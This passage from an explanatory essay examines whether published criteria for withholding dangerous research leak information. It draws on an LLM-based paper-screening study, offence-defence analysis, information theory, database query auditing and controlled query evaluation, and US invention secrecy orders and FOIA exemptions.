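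The scores within the relevant group are less trustworthy. On the filtered papers, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 1.16 across all the criteria, while a second model gave 0.19. When the researchers measured how consistently GPT-4.1 scored from one run to the next, none of the 17 criteria reached the standard they cite for reliable conclusions, and only 8 reached the lower standard for exploratory work. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the scores against human judgement at scale, and that titles and abstracts omit most of the technical detail. They also stress that a flag shows that information is available, not that anybody could use it to do harm.

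The study gives the premise limited support. It shows that somebody can use published categories to search thousands of papers with little labour, but not how often such a search finds a real hazard. The researchers could not say whether their list of 64 directions was right 90 per cent of the time or no more often than chance. They also did not test whether the model could find worrying papers equally well without the official categories, in which case the categories would have added nothing. All the flagged papers were already public, whereas the argument concerns what a framework's authors know privately.

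Sharma and colleagues published a kind of framework when they released their prompts and scoring rubrics so that others could verify the work. In their impact statement, they warn that people might misuse such tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research, but they do not mention that an adversary might use them as a search aid.

### Who gains more

A leak can help defenders too. In the example, defenders get the same list of 8 directions as the adversary. Suppose defenders can prepare for 8 of the 64 directions and the adversary can try 8. Without a list, both sides choose at random, and the adversary tries the dangerous direction and finds it undefended about 10.9 per cent of the time. If the laboratory publishes the list and defenders prepare for everything on it, the adversary does best to try unlisted directions, and succeeds 1.4 per cent of the time. But if no defence exists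 against any of the 64, publishing the list raises the adversary's chance from 12.5 to 90 per cent.

Where defences work, sending the list privately to defenders would reduce the chance to 1.25 per cent if the laboratory could reach everybody who needs to prepare. That is hardly better than publishing the list. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger where there is no defence.

Shevlane and Dafoe call this comparison the offence-defence balance of knowledge. They borrow the term from international relations, where it describes how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. For a piece of knowledge, it means how much attackers benefit compared with defenders in a given situation. The balance depends partly on whether each side would have learned it anyway and whether each could use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether a solution exists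 and how hard it is to spread.

Disclosing a software flaw tends to favour defenders. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gains less time.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He admitted that the only simple, fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, and people would have had to change locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering favours the attacker even more, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

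Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI research resembles software security less than many AI researchers assume. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are difficult to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively conclude that publication harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, so the other benefits of publishing could still outweigh the harm.

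Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis concerns research results, which contain more technical detail than a framework does. A framework mostly benefits defenders by warning them. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is redundant if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, and valuable if there are many hidden weaknesses. But a warning about hidden weaknesses is also more useful to attackers. Criteria that tell defenders nothing new are probably harmless, while criteria that teach defenders a great deal are likely to teach adversaries something too.

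*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that nearly everyone needs to defend their computer systems and relatively few people attack them, so defenders gain a lot by sharing information. They can even learn from forums where attackers exchange techniques. Defenders' greater numbers matter less for a framework that covers dangerous pathogens, because potential victims can't protect themselves with a vaccine that nobody has developed.

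Researchers may also respond to a published warning by looking for attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising weakness makes a clearer paper than a gradual improvement in security, and that later work can easily overturn a claimed defence. If so, criteria that draw attention to a class of weaknesses might lead to several papers on exploiting them before anyone publishes a good defence. The paper presents this as a likely effect of incentives and cites only indirect evidence.

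*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes itself in its impact statement as a potential attention hazard, because it shows that models can lower a barrier to dangerous experiments. It argues that publication was still justified, because concealing the finding would have left the people who design safeguards unaware of a rapidly changing risk. The argument is plausible because those people can act on the warning by restricting access to the models. But researchers who want to publish have an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion.

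A framework's authors can also learn from its readers. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasts open source software with a minefield. Programmers publish their code partly because outsiders will find mistakes in it, while an army has little to learn from outsiders about where its mines are. A general scoring rule is more like the code, since readers can point out what it overlooks. A framework that lists specific fears is more like a map of the mines, and its authors have less to learn from publishing it.

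### Rules about publishing the rules

A second rule, for deciding whether to publish the criteria, might also leak information, and so might a third rule for deciding whether to publish the second. If the leak grew at every level, the authors could never safely explain any of their decisions. A standard theorem from information theory suggests that the leak need not grow.

The theorem uses a measure called mutual information. In his lecture notes, Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines the mutual information between X and Y as

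I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once somebody knows Y. Both are in bits. With 64 equally likely directions the uncertainty is 6 bits, because six halvings reduce 64 possibilities to one. After the list of 8 that is right 90 per cent of the time, about 3.75 bits remain, so the list leaks about 2.25 bits.

The theorem, the data-processing inequality, concerns a chain in which Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y. It states that

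I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)

so Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. For example, a photocopy of a photograph can't show more of a room than the photograph does. The proof is short. Somebody who has both Y and Z knows no more about X than somebody who has Y alone, because Z contains nothing about X that didn't come through Y. Somebody who has only Z can't know more than somebody who has both.

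The inequality is well established, but its application to disclosure rules is an inference, not a published result. Let X be the hazards, Y the criteria, and Z the second rule together with any decisions made under it. If the people who write and apply the second rule consult only the criteria, readers cannot learn more about the hazards from that rule than from the criteria. The same holds for the third rule compared with the second, and so on. Publishing every level would therefore leak exactly as much as publishing the criteria alone.

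In the example, suppose that the 64 directions are divided equally among eight fields and that the criteria single out one field. The second rule is to keep the criteria confidential if they concern living organisms, as four of the fields do. A reader who hears that the laboratory has kept its criteria confidential under this rule will concentrate on the 32 directions in those four fields. This reduces the average search from 32.5 tries to 18.3, which is a smaller leak than disclosing the criteria, which would reduce it to 7.7. A reader who later obtained the criteria would learn nothing more from the second rule.

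Errors at each level make the leak smaller still. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* describes a stronger version of the inequality for noisy channels. If a channel reverses a yes-or-no message one time in ten, at most 64 per cent of the information the message carried about its subject survives. After five such channels in a row, at most 11 per cent survives.

This reassurance holds only if nobody at a higher level consults the hazards directly. If a ministry has its own intelligence and orders the laboratory to keep its criteria secret because it knows they are correct, the order gives readers information that the criteria did not contain. Tulsiani's notes include an example of how much two such sources can reveal together. Someone tosses two coins and records whether they match. Neither the second coin nor the record alone reveals how the first coin landed, but the two together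 do.

The inequality also does not limit what decisions about particular findings reveal. A reviewer deciding whether to publish a finding has to look at the finding as well as the criteria, so the decision can leak information that the criteria do not.

A leak of only a few bits can also do great harm. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that mutual information is an average, which suits a channel that people use many times but not an adversary who sees one message. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example in which two systems handle a secret number of 128 binary digits. The first prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the first 17 digits. The first leaks slightly less on average, about 16.2 bits compared with 17, but it gives an adversary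 the entire secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 111 digits to guess.

The average number of tries can be misleading in the same way. Suppose a framework names the dangerous direction one time in ten and otherwise reveals nothing. The average search falls only from 32.5 tries to 29.4, but an adversary limited to one try now succeeds 11.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with the list of 8.

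Issa and colleagues therefore measure how many times more likely a correct guess becomes. They consider every secret that depends on the hidden information, because a designer may not know which one the adversary wants. By this measure, called maximal leakage, the list of 8 makes a correct first guess 7.2 times as likely, which is a leakage of 2.85 bits.

Maximal leakage also obeys the data-processing inequality, so a higher rule still leaks no more than the criteria. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) reports a similar agreement for computer programs. A more detailed version of an observation ranks as more revealing whether the measure is information, the chance of guessing or the expected number of guesses. None of these measures reflects the consequences of a correct guess. The same 2.85 bits matter far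 more if the secret is how to start a pandemic than if it is how to pick a lock.

The criteria leak nothing only if they are independent of the hazards, meaning the authors would have written the same criteria whichever direction was dangerous. In the example, this is the list that is right 12.5 per cent of the time, and it would be as useless to the laboratory's own reviewers as to the adversary. Authors can do better by basing their criteria entirely on public knowledge. A well-informed adversary learns nothing new from such criteria, and they can still help a newcomer who hasn't read the literature. But they will miss a hazard that only the authors know about, unless it falls into a class that others already fear.

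## When a refusal gives away a secret: formal results

Each refusal by an institution can reveal information, even if the criteria behind it reveal none. Computer scientists have studied this problem since at least the early 1980s, in databases that hold confidential records but answer questions about them. They can prove exact results because a database's owner can list the secrets and record every question asked.

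### Three numbers that add up to 15

Suppose a company lets its staff ask a database for salary totals and maximums but wants to keep each person's salary private. In query auditing, a program called an auditor checks each answer before the database gives it. If the answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal someone's salary, the auditor refuses.

The auditor has to consider combinations of answers because answers that are harmless separately can together reveal a secret. In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov gives an example in which the larger of the first and second numbers is 9 and the larger of the first and third is 4. The first number can't be more than 4, so the second must be 9.

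What the asker already knows about the data also matters. Another of Shmatikov's examples has four unknown numbers and three answers: x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. If the numbers could be anything, these equations have infinitely many solutions and don't determine any of the four. But if the asker knows that each number is either 0 or 1, there is only one solution. The last two equations make x and y equal, and they can't both be 1 because the first total would then be more than 1. So x and y are 0, and w and z are 1.

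An auditor that checks a finished list of answers can only find leaks that have already happened. Running the same check before each answer and refusing whenever it fails doesn't prevent leaks either. An example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, which Shmatikov reproduces, shows why.

A database holds three numbers, and an auditor refuses any query whose answer would let someone work out the value of a particular one. Someone asks for the sum, and the database answers 15. The same person asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses. The average is 5, so the largest number is at least 5. If it were more than 5, the asker would learn its value but not which of the three it was, and the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The largest number must therefore be exactly 5, which means all three are 5 and the refusal has revealed the whole database.

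In a second example from the same lecture, every number lies between 0 and 100, and nobody may learn any of them to within one unit. Someone asks for the sum of the first two, and the auditor refuses. It would refuse only if both numbers were between 0 and 1 or both were between 99 and 100, because any other sum would leave each number a possible range wider than one unit. The asker then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers and is told it is 50. The second number therefore can't be 99 or more, so the first two are both between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50. Without the earlier refusal, the answer 50 would have shown only that the second and third numbers were each between 0 and 50.

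The auditor's mistake was avoidable. It checked the second sum against its earlier answers but not against its own refusal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditor that works out everything each refusal reveals and uses it in later decisions. Such an auditor could have detected that answering the second question was dangerous. But keeping a record of refusals is not enough to protect the three 5s, because the refusal itself revealed them.

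### Refusals that the asker could have predicted

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim first published a solution, called simulatable auditing, in 2005 and describe it in *Denials leak information* (2013). The auditor must decide whether to refuse a question using only that question and the earlier questions and answers, without looking at the data. The asker has the same information, so could run the same program and predict the decision.

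To decide without looking at the actual numbers, the auditor considers every set of numbers that fits the answers it has already given. It refuses if answering the new question would expose a protected value in any of those sets. In Nissim's example, three 5s fit a sum of 15, so the auditor always refuses to give the largest number. The asker can no longer tell from the refusal whether all three numbers are 5.

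A line of probability theory is enough to prove that such a refusal leaks nothing. Let x be one possible content of the database, h everything the asker knows before the decision, and R a refusal. Bayes' rule gives

P(x | h, R) = P(x | h) × P(R | x, h) / P(R | h)

Because the auditor ignores the real data, the chance of a refusal given h is the same for every x, so the two probabilities in the fraction cancel. That leaves P(x | h, R) = P(x | h), which means the refusal doesn't change what the asker believes about x. The Glomar reply works for this reason when an agency gives it to everyone who asks about a subject.

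The proof covers only the refusals. A program that answers every question is also simulatable, since anyone can predict that it will never refuse, but it protects nothing. The auditor still has to check that the answers it gives are safe.

Simulatable auditing can mean refusing many harmless questions. Suppose the three numbers in Nissim's example are whole numbers from 0 to 10. They can add up to 15 in 91 ways. An auditor that looks at the data refuses to give the largest number only when all three are 5, which is one of those ways, while a simulatable auditor refuses in all 91. If the numbers are 2, 4 and 9, for example, it withholds the answer "9", which would have done no harm.

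The same problem arises when the aim is to limit how confident the asker can become. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, another set of slides, begins with a rule that rejects a question if the answer would lead the asker to give the true secret a probability above 15 per cent. Suppose an employer thinks that an applicant is equally likely to be any age from 21 to 40, and asks whether she is under 25. A yes would leave four ages at 25 per cent each, while a no would leave sixteen at about 6 per cent each. If the system applies the rule only to her real age, it rejects the question only when she is under 25, so a rejection reveals that she is. The solution in the slides is to check the limit against every possible secret, so that the system rejects the question whatever her age.

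How often an auditor must refuse depends on what people ask. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) reported in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that an auditor of sum queries can protect a large database with few refusals. This is plausible, because a total for thousands of people reveals little about any one of them. Narrower questions probably require more refusals.

An auditor can also refuse less often if its owner accepts a weaker guarantee. In the whole-number version of Nissim's example, it could refuse whenever the largest number is 5 or 6. That covers 10 of the 91 combinations, so a refusal no longer reveals that all three numbers are 5, and the auditor can answer in the other 81. The asker still learns from a refusal that every number is between 3 and 6, and the chance of three 5s rises from 1 in 91 to 1 in 10.

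### Refusing, lying and doing both

Researchers in a related field, controlled query evaluation, have studied how few extra refusals are enough to protect a secret. Their systems use a program called a censor, which has a list of statements to protect and a log of what the user presumably knows. Before each answer, the censor checks whether the log and the answer together would imply a protected statement.

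The list can contain two kinds of entry. A potential secret protects a statement but not its negation. In an example from Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, a database of job applicants must not reveal to an employer that an applicant has cancer, but it may reveal that she doesn't. A secrecy protects both the statement and its negation. After a strike ballot, for example, a manager should learn neither that an employee voted for the strike nor that she voted against it.

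A direct question removes most of a potential secret's apparent advantage, which is that it needs less protection. Suppose the employer knows that cancer is on the list and asks whether the applicant has it. If the censor refuses only when the true answer is yes, a refusal reveals that the applicant has cancer, so the censor must also refuse when the answer is no. A healthy applicant, whom the truth would have helped, then gets the same refusal as a sick one.

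Biskup and Weibert define a system as secure if, for any series of questions and any potential secret, there is another possible database that would have produced the same answers and in which the secret is false. The user then can't tell which of the two databases is real.

This definition only requires the harmless alternative to be possible, however unlikely. Biskup and Tadros, in *Policy-Based Secrecy in the Runs & Systems Framework and Controlled Query Evaluation*, treat what to hide, from whom, how well and when as separate questions, and use the same standard of possibility for "how well". An employer who is 99 per cent sure that an applicant has cancer still can't rule out that she is healthy, so by this standard the system has kept the secret. Biskup and Tadros note that other researchers have added probabilities to the underlying model, which would allow a stricter standard.

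When a database is incomplete, the answer "I don't know" can also reveal a secret. For example, if a clinic records blood pressure for every patient except those on the cancer ward, answering that there is no reading for someone reveals the diagnosis. Biskup and Weibert's censor therefore sometimes refuses to answer instead of disclosing that the database lacks the information. They found three kinds of case in which the censor has to refuse only to disguise its other refusals, and they proved that, under their assumptions, no censor could work with fewer.

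One of those assumptions is that the user knows both the list and how the censor works. Earlier research had found that censors can be less strict if the user doesn't know the list. For example, if an employer doesn't know whether the list protects illness or health, a refusal to discuss an applicant's cancer is ambiguous, but any real employer would guess that it protects illness. Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*, give a similar example of a government employee who works as a spy, a job anyone would expect the government to hide. They assume that an attacker knows the list, the censor's method and the general rules of the subject, and lacks only the data. They compare this to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

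A system could also lie. Biskup and Bonatti (2002), in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, brought refusing, lying and a combination of the two into one framework. Their later paper, *Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems* (2004), compares all twelve cases, which come from two kinds of list, two kinds of user (one who knows the list and one who doesn't) and three methods. The simplest way to see the differences between refusing and lying is to ask directly about a secret:

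| What the list protects | Does the user know the list? | Reply from a system that only refuses | Reply from a system that only lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| That she has cancer | No | A refusal if she has it, "no" if she doesn't | "No" in both cases |
| That she has cancer | Yes | A refusal in both cases | "No" in both cases |
| How she voted | No | A refusal in both cases | The wrong side |
| How she voted | Yes | A refusal in both cases | The wrong side, so the user can work out the right one |

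Lying has the advantage that a user who doesn't expect it won't notice, but the lies have to be consistent. Suppose the list protects two statements, that a patient has AIDS and that she has cancer, and she has cancer. A user asks whether she has either disease. Answering "yes" doesn't reveal which. But if the user then asks about cancer, the system has to answer "no", and the user will conclude that she has AIDS, which is false but still a conclusion the list forbids. To prevent this, the system has to lie in answer to the first question too. In general, a system that lies has to hide both each secret and the fact that at least one of them is true.

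A system that refuses doesn't have this problem, because it can truthfully answer that the patient has one of the two diseases and then refuse to discuss either. This probably helps to explain a result in Biskup's *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (2000). When the list contains secrecies and the user doesn't know it, refusal can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers.

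When the user knows the list of potential secrets, refusing and lying each have a drawback. A system that only refuses can't confirm that a healthy applicant is healthy, and one that only lies must give false answers to vague questions. Biskup and Bonatti's combined method lies when only the true answer would reveal a secret, and refuses when both the true answer and the lie would. If the user asks whether the patient has either disease, the system truthfully answers "yes". It then refuses to say whether the patient has AIDS or whether the patient has cancer, because "yes" would reveal that disease and "no" would imply the other. If the user asks only whether a healthy applicant has cancer, it truthfully answers "no". Biskup and Bonatti proved that this method is secure for both kinds of list when the user knows the list, and that it can give more truthful answers than refusing or lying alone.

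However, more truthful answers do not always give more information. An employer who knows the method knows that the system would have answered "no" for an applicant with cancer, and so learns no more from a healthy applicant's "no" than from a refusal. That "no" can only reassure someone who doesn't know that the system lies, and the system misleads the same person about applicants who are ill. Biskup and Weibert prefer refusal where people depend on the answers, as when doctors and nurses choose a patient's medication.

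### Facts that are secret only together

Recent work allows more precise lists. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies*, an article by five of the researchers involved, explains that an older kind of rule could forbid a hospital to reveal that it had admitted any patients. Hiding this is pointless because everyone knows that hospitals have patients. The newer rules, called epistemic dependencies, describe what the user may know. One can protect patients' identities while letting the hospital acknowledge that it has patients. Another can let the system reveal a patient's admission only if it can also reveal that the patient consented to the disclosure.

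An optimal censor reveals as much as it can without breaking the rules, but two optimal censors of the same data may reveal different facts. A cautious system might therefore give only the answers that every optimal censor would allow. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) shows that this approach is secure for yes-or-no questions that join their conditions with "and", but that the proof does not extend to questions that use "or".

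In an invented example, only people with a certain illness take both drug A and drug B, so a hospital forbids anyone to learn that a patient takes both. For a patient who does, one optimal censor reveals that she takes A and hides that she takes B, and another does the reverse. The cautious system answers "no" when a user asks whether she takes A, because the second censor would hide it, and "no" when asked about B, because the first would. But it answers "yes" when asked whether she takes A or B, because both censors would allow that answer. If she took only one of the drugs, the system would have answered "yes" to the question about that drug, and if she took neither, it would have answered "no" to the third question. The user can therefore infer that she takes both.

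The researchers fix this by finding the facts that all optimal censors reveal and answering every question from those facts alone. The example has no such facts, so the system answers "no" three times, as it would for a patient who takes neither drug.

Bonatti and colleagues' approach hides less. Their system keeps a record of what a user has asked and answers truthfully for as long as it safely can, a property they call the longest honeymoon. It would truthfully answer that the patient takes A and then falsely deny that she takes B, so to the user she appears to take only A. They argue that users probably ask their most important questions first, and that a system can't predict the later ones.

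This makes the order of the questions important. If two users ask about one drug each and then share the answers, they can defeat a system that keeps a separate record for each user, so the safe course is to treat them as a single user. The method can also require a lot of computing. For yes-or-no questions about data in a simple format, the system can turn the check into an ordinary database query. But when a user asks for a list, such as all the patients who take a certain drug, the calculation can become impractically slow as the database grows.

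### From databases to dangerous research

Failure-First's disclosure framework scores findings using details only the project has seen, so its rule for withholding them is not simulatable. To stop its refusals from leaking information, the project would have to decide using only features the public already knows, such as the topic, and withhold every finding on a restricted topic, including the harmless ones.

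The example of the patient with two drugs also applies to research, where two findings may be dangerous only together. If a journal publishes whatever is safe at the time, it will publish the first paper to arrive and reject the second, even if the second would have done more good. Since anyone can read a published paper, the journal has to treat all its readers as one user.

Manuscripts pose a problem that databases don't. In query auditing, the person asking the question hasn't seen the data, but scientists who submit a paper have already seen their results. Suppose a journal declares that it will withhold every paper on how a certain virus might evade vaccines, whatever the result. Readers can predict its decision on any such paper, so the decision reveals nothing. But if the journal then announces that it has withheld one, readers learn that somebody had a result worth writing up. The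 proof for simulatable rules assumes that the adversary already knows the question, so it doesn't cover what readers learn from the fact that a paper was submitted.

A journal can hardly lie. A false statement can mislead defenders as well as poisoners, as shown by the mistaken claim that no antitoxin worked against the new botulinum toxin. To lie consistently, a journal would also have to deny knowing of any danger at all, which would be awkward if it had published a framework for handling dangers.

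A censor also needs an accurate log of what the user knows. Biskup and Weibert's proof requires that this knowledge doesn't already imply any of the secrets. For research, the log would have to cover the scientific literature and whatever each adversary has discovered privately, and nobody can compile that. A single overlooked fact can matter, as in the three equations, where knowing that each number is 0 or 1 reveals all four numbers. Even a perfect refusal limits only what adversaries learn from the institution that refuses, and those with a laboratory can run the experiment themselves.

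The most serious difference is that a database's owner can list a question without knowing the answer, while experts in dual-use research usually list a topic because they believe it contains a real danger. In the database, "Does she have cancer?" is on the list for every job applicant, so its presence reveals nothing about any one applicant's health. A dual-use list is more like a clinic's list that protects the cancer status of only one named patient. Anyone who saw that list would infer that the patient has cancer, without having to ask any questions.

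The security proofs don't cover this leak, because they compare the real database with a harmless one under the same list. If the authors wrote the list after looking at the data, the harmless database might have led them to write a different list, and a reader who has seen the actual list could then rule the harmless database out. Even if secrecy requires only that a harmless database remain possible to the reader, the secret is safe only if the authors might have written the same list had the danger not existed.

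The laboratory with 64 research directions shows how large this gap can be. Suppose it publishes its list of 8 and then refuses every question about those 8, whatever it knows. Anyone can predict the refusals, so they leak nothing, but the list itself shortens the adversary's search by about three quarters. As is usual with a simulatable rule, the laboratory also refuses to discuss harmless topics, since at least seven of the eight directions are harmless.

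Criteria don't always leak in this way. A rule against publishing complete production methods for any pathogen resembles the question about cancer because it applies equally to dangerous and harmless ones. A reader can't tell from the rule which pathogen worries the authors most.

The formal models also leave out attention hazards. They assume a user who can already think of every question and draw every logical conclusion, so a list entry can't give that user a new idea.

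An institution might respond by keeping its list secret. In the results for unknown lists, a censor can refuse less often, which seems to favour secrecy. But these results hold only while users don't know what is on the list, and each refusal that becomes public gives them another chance to guess.

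## Keeping the criteria secret

Some institutions keep their criteria secret because they accept that the criteria would reveal sensitive information. The US government hides a list of technologies that it uses to screen patent applications. In 2006 the US Department of Energy withheld parts of a guide to declassifying old records and explained why in a letter.

### Screening inventions against a hidden list

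A patent normally gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can issue a secrecy order that blocks the patent and restricts whom the inventor may tell. Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that an inventor who breaks the order risks a fine, imprisonment and the loss of the patent. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it.

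*The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (U.S. Patent and Trademark Office, 1991) describes two stages of screening for inventions in which the government has no apparent stake. Patent examiners pick out applications whose publication "might be detrimental" to national security and show them to the defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication "would be detrimental", it recommends a secrecy order. The examiners' main guidance is the Patent Security Category Review List. According to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991), about 50 examiners then had clearance for this work, and the list was classified "confidential".

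The procedure and the general test are public. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the Patent Office still describes the test as whether publication would be detrimental to national security. The government keeps secret only the list that examiners use to interpret this test.

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to official figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Patent Office had imposed 356 new orders in the previous twelve months, nearly three times as many as in the year before, and rescinded 40. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article evidently updated since, gives the same total, with 102 new orders and 30 rescinded. Neither source is official, but their figures are consistent with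 the official total for 2024.

Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Private inventors received about 15 a year between 2020 and 2024, from a system that handles roughly 600,000 applications a year.

In November 2009 Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' work on government secrecy, requested the Department of Defense's current *Patent Security Category Review List* (2009). The Federation reported the following year that officials had refused and that an appeal was pending. The appeal produced 32 pages, which showed the titles of 22 groups of technology, such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply", with the entries blacked out.

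Nestor points out that the titles match those of a 1971 edition and that the size of each box gives a rough idea of how many entries it hides. A reader who compares the two editions can also see that the Department of Justice has joined the agencies named as interested in patent applications.

Nestor describes the current list as classified and says that attempts to obtain a modern edition have produced almost nothing readable. The 2009 edition was marked "For Official Use Only", a label that agencies put on sensitive but unclassified documents. The government may have classified the list since then, or Nestor may be using the word loosely.

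### Solar cells and inflatable boats

The government has declassified the 1971 edition. A researcher, Michael Ravnitzky, obtained a copy, which includes amendments up to 1994.

Most entries in the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's *Patent Security Category Review List* (1971) concern obviously military inventions, such as torpedoes and bomb sights. Others, including inflatable boats, fire-resistant paints and heaters for people in vehicles, would have surprised a civilian inventor. The list includes solar generators if they are more than 20 per cent efficient, well above what solar cells achieved in 1971, and other energy conversion systems if they are more than 70 to 80 per cent efficient.

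The Federation asks whether publishing such inventions could really have harmed national security. But an entry meant only that an agency wanted to see the application, so the list doesn't show whether the government suppressed any solar inventions. The wording also doesn't make clear whether the 20 per cent limit applied to every agency. The Army may have wanted to see only the most efficient generators, while NASA and the Air Force wanted to see all of them.

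Some notes record what an agency didn't want. The Navy had no interest in minor improvements to mechanical time fuses, and the Air Force had no interest in landing gear or corrosion inhibitors. A foreign government could have used these notes, together with dozens of numerical limits, to work out what the American armed forces considered an advance and what routine.

The entry on lasers gives the clearest example of why the government might hide the list. A note there, which an editor later marked obsolete, warned examiners that the term "gas dynamic laser" was itself classified. Examiners could hardly watch for a term they had never seen, so the list had to include the classified term.

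### The Energy Department's reason

Aftergood had already received a partly blacked-out document from another department. In February 2006 he asked the Department of Energy for its *Historical Records Declassification Guide*, which reviewers use to decide what information in records more than 25 years old must stay secret.

The Department of Energy (2006) sent him the guide that June with deletions. In the covering letter, it argued that the deleted passages would give terrorists "access to the methodology used in protecting this information" and so risk helping them get around the protections. This is close to the argument for recursive dual-use, and it came twenty years before Failure-First's blog post. The department withheld these passages as sensitive even though it described them as unclassified.

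The letter doesn't explain how a terrorist would get around any safeguards. Someone who learns that a fact is secret still doesn't know the fact, and the guards and locks around it work as well as before.

The pages the department released suggest a better argument. Each entry in the guide describes a kind of information and gives a code for the reason it must stay secret and a date or event when the secrecy ends. Code 2 covers information that would help with weapons of mass destruction, and code 8 covers emergency plans and current weaknesses in important installations. One sample entry expires on 30 June 2035, another after 40 years, and a third, which identifies a human source, never expires automatically. A complete set of entries would therefore help an adversary identify which facts expose a current weakness and which ones the department expects to matter longest.

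The department released the codes and the chapter titles, which include "Unrecovered Nuclear Weapons and Classified Components". These reveal little, since the public already knew that the United States had lost nuclear weapons and never found some of them. The department withheld only the detailed entries, the part of its criteria that depended most on what it privately knew.

### How the legal ground disappeared

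The department withheld those entries under exemption 2 of FOIA. The argument about circumvention came from a case that began when Michael Crooker, a federal prisoner, asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms for a training manual. According to LexPlug's *Michael Alan Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms*, the manual covered the surveillance of "Premises, Vehicles and Persons".

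In 1981 a federal appeals court let the bureau withhold parts of the manual. According to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*, the court's test required the document to be predominantly internal and its disclosure to create a significant risk that people would circumvent the agency's regulations or the law. Officials called this use of the exemption "High 2".

The exemption covers matters "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". The Energy Department left out the word "personnel" when it quoted this clause in its letter. Five years later, the Supreme Court based its decision on the meaning of that word.

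In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a Washington State resident had asked for data and maps showing how far an explosion at a naval base in Puget Sound might reach. The Navy refused because the maps might help somebody attack the base. The court ruled 8–1 that exemption 2 covers only records about employment matters, such as hiring and pay, and this ended High 2. The majority accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in security but told it to use other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one. Justice Breyer dissented and would have kept an interpretation that had worked for 30 years.

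An agency that wants to hide its criteria now has several narrower options:

| FOIA exemption | What an agency may withhold | Difficulty in using it for criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information | The criteria must qualify for classification themselves |
| 3 | Information that another law protects | Congress must have passed a suitable law |
| 5 | Internal advice and discussion before a decision | It doesn't cover rules that the agency has adopted |
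| 7(E) | Law enforcement techniques, and guidelines that could help people break the law | The agency must have compiled the records for law enforcement |
| 7(F) | Law enforcement records that could endanger somebody's life | The same |

Exemption 7(E) preserves much of the reasoning in Crooker's case, so the bureau could probably still withhold its manual. The Energy Department would have more difficulty, because a guide to reviewing old records is not obviously a law enforcement document. The department could classify the missing passages or rely on another law. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, protects some unclassified nuclear information, including security plans for nuclear facilities. At the end of 2011, Congress also responded to the Navy's problem by letting the Defense Department withhold certain unclassified information about the security of critical infrastructure.

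The cover of the 2009 patent list cites exemptions 2 and 3, but the Defense Department's reply to Aftergood's appeal relies on exemption 5. *Milner* may explain the change, though the reply doesn't mention it. Exemption 5 looks like a weak basis for withholding the list. In a 1975 case involving the retailer Sears, Roebuck, the Supreme Court said that exemption 5 does not protect the rules an agency works by, because agencies should not have secret law. A list that examiners use every day seems to be such a rule. The department could answer that the list only starts a discussion, since an agency still has to decide whether each invention is dangerous.

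Since 2016, agencies have also been unable to use Exemption 5 to protect internal deliberations in records that were at least 25 years old when somebody requested them. The department should therefore release the May 2009 list to anyone who requests it after May 2034, unless it finds another exemption.

### Steering around a known limit

A government might also hide its criteria because people who know a limit can stay just below it. The 1971 list would have made this easy. The Army wanted to see fuel cell applications only if they mentioned a military use, and the same condition applied to computers with artificial intelligence. The armed services were especially interested in applications that gave performance figures such as range or accuracy. An inventor who wanted to avoid a secrecy order could have left out the military uses and the figures. The published patent would still have had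 to explain how to build the device, so a foreign army could have learned nearly as much from it.

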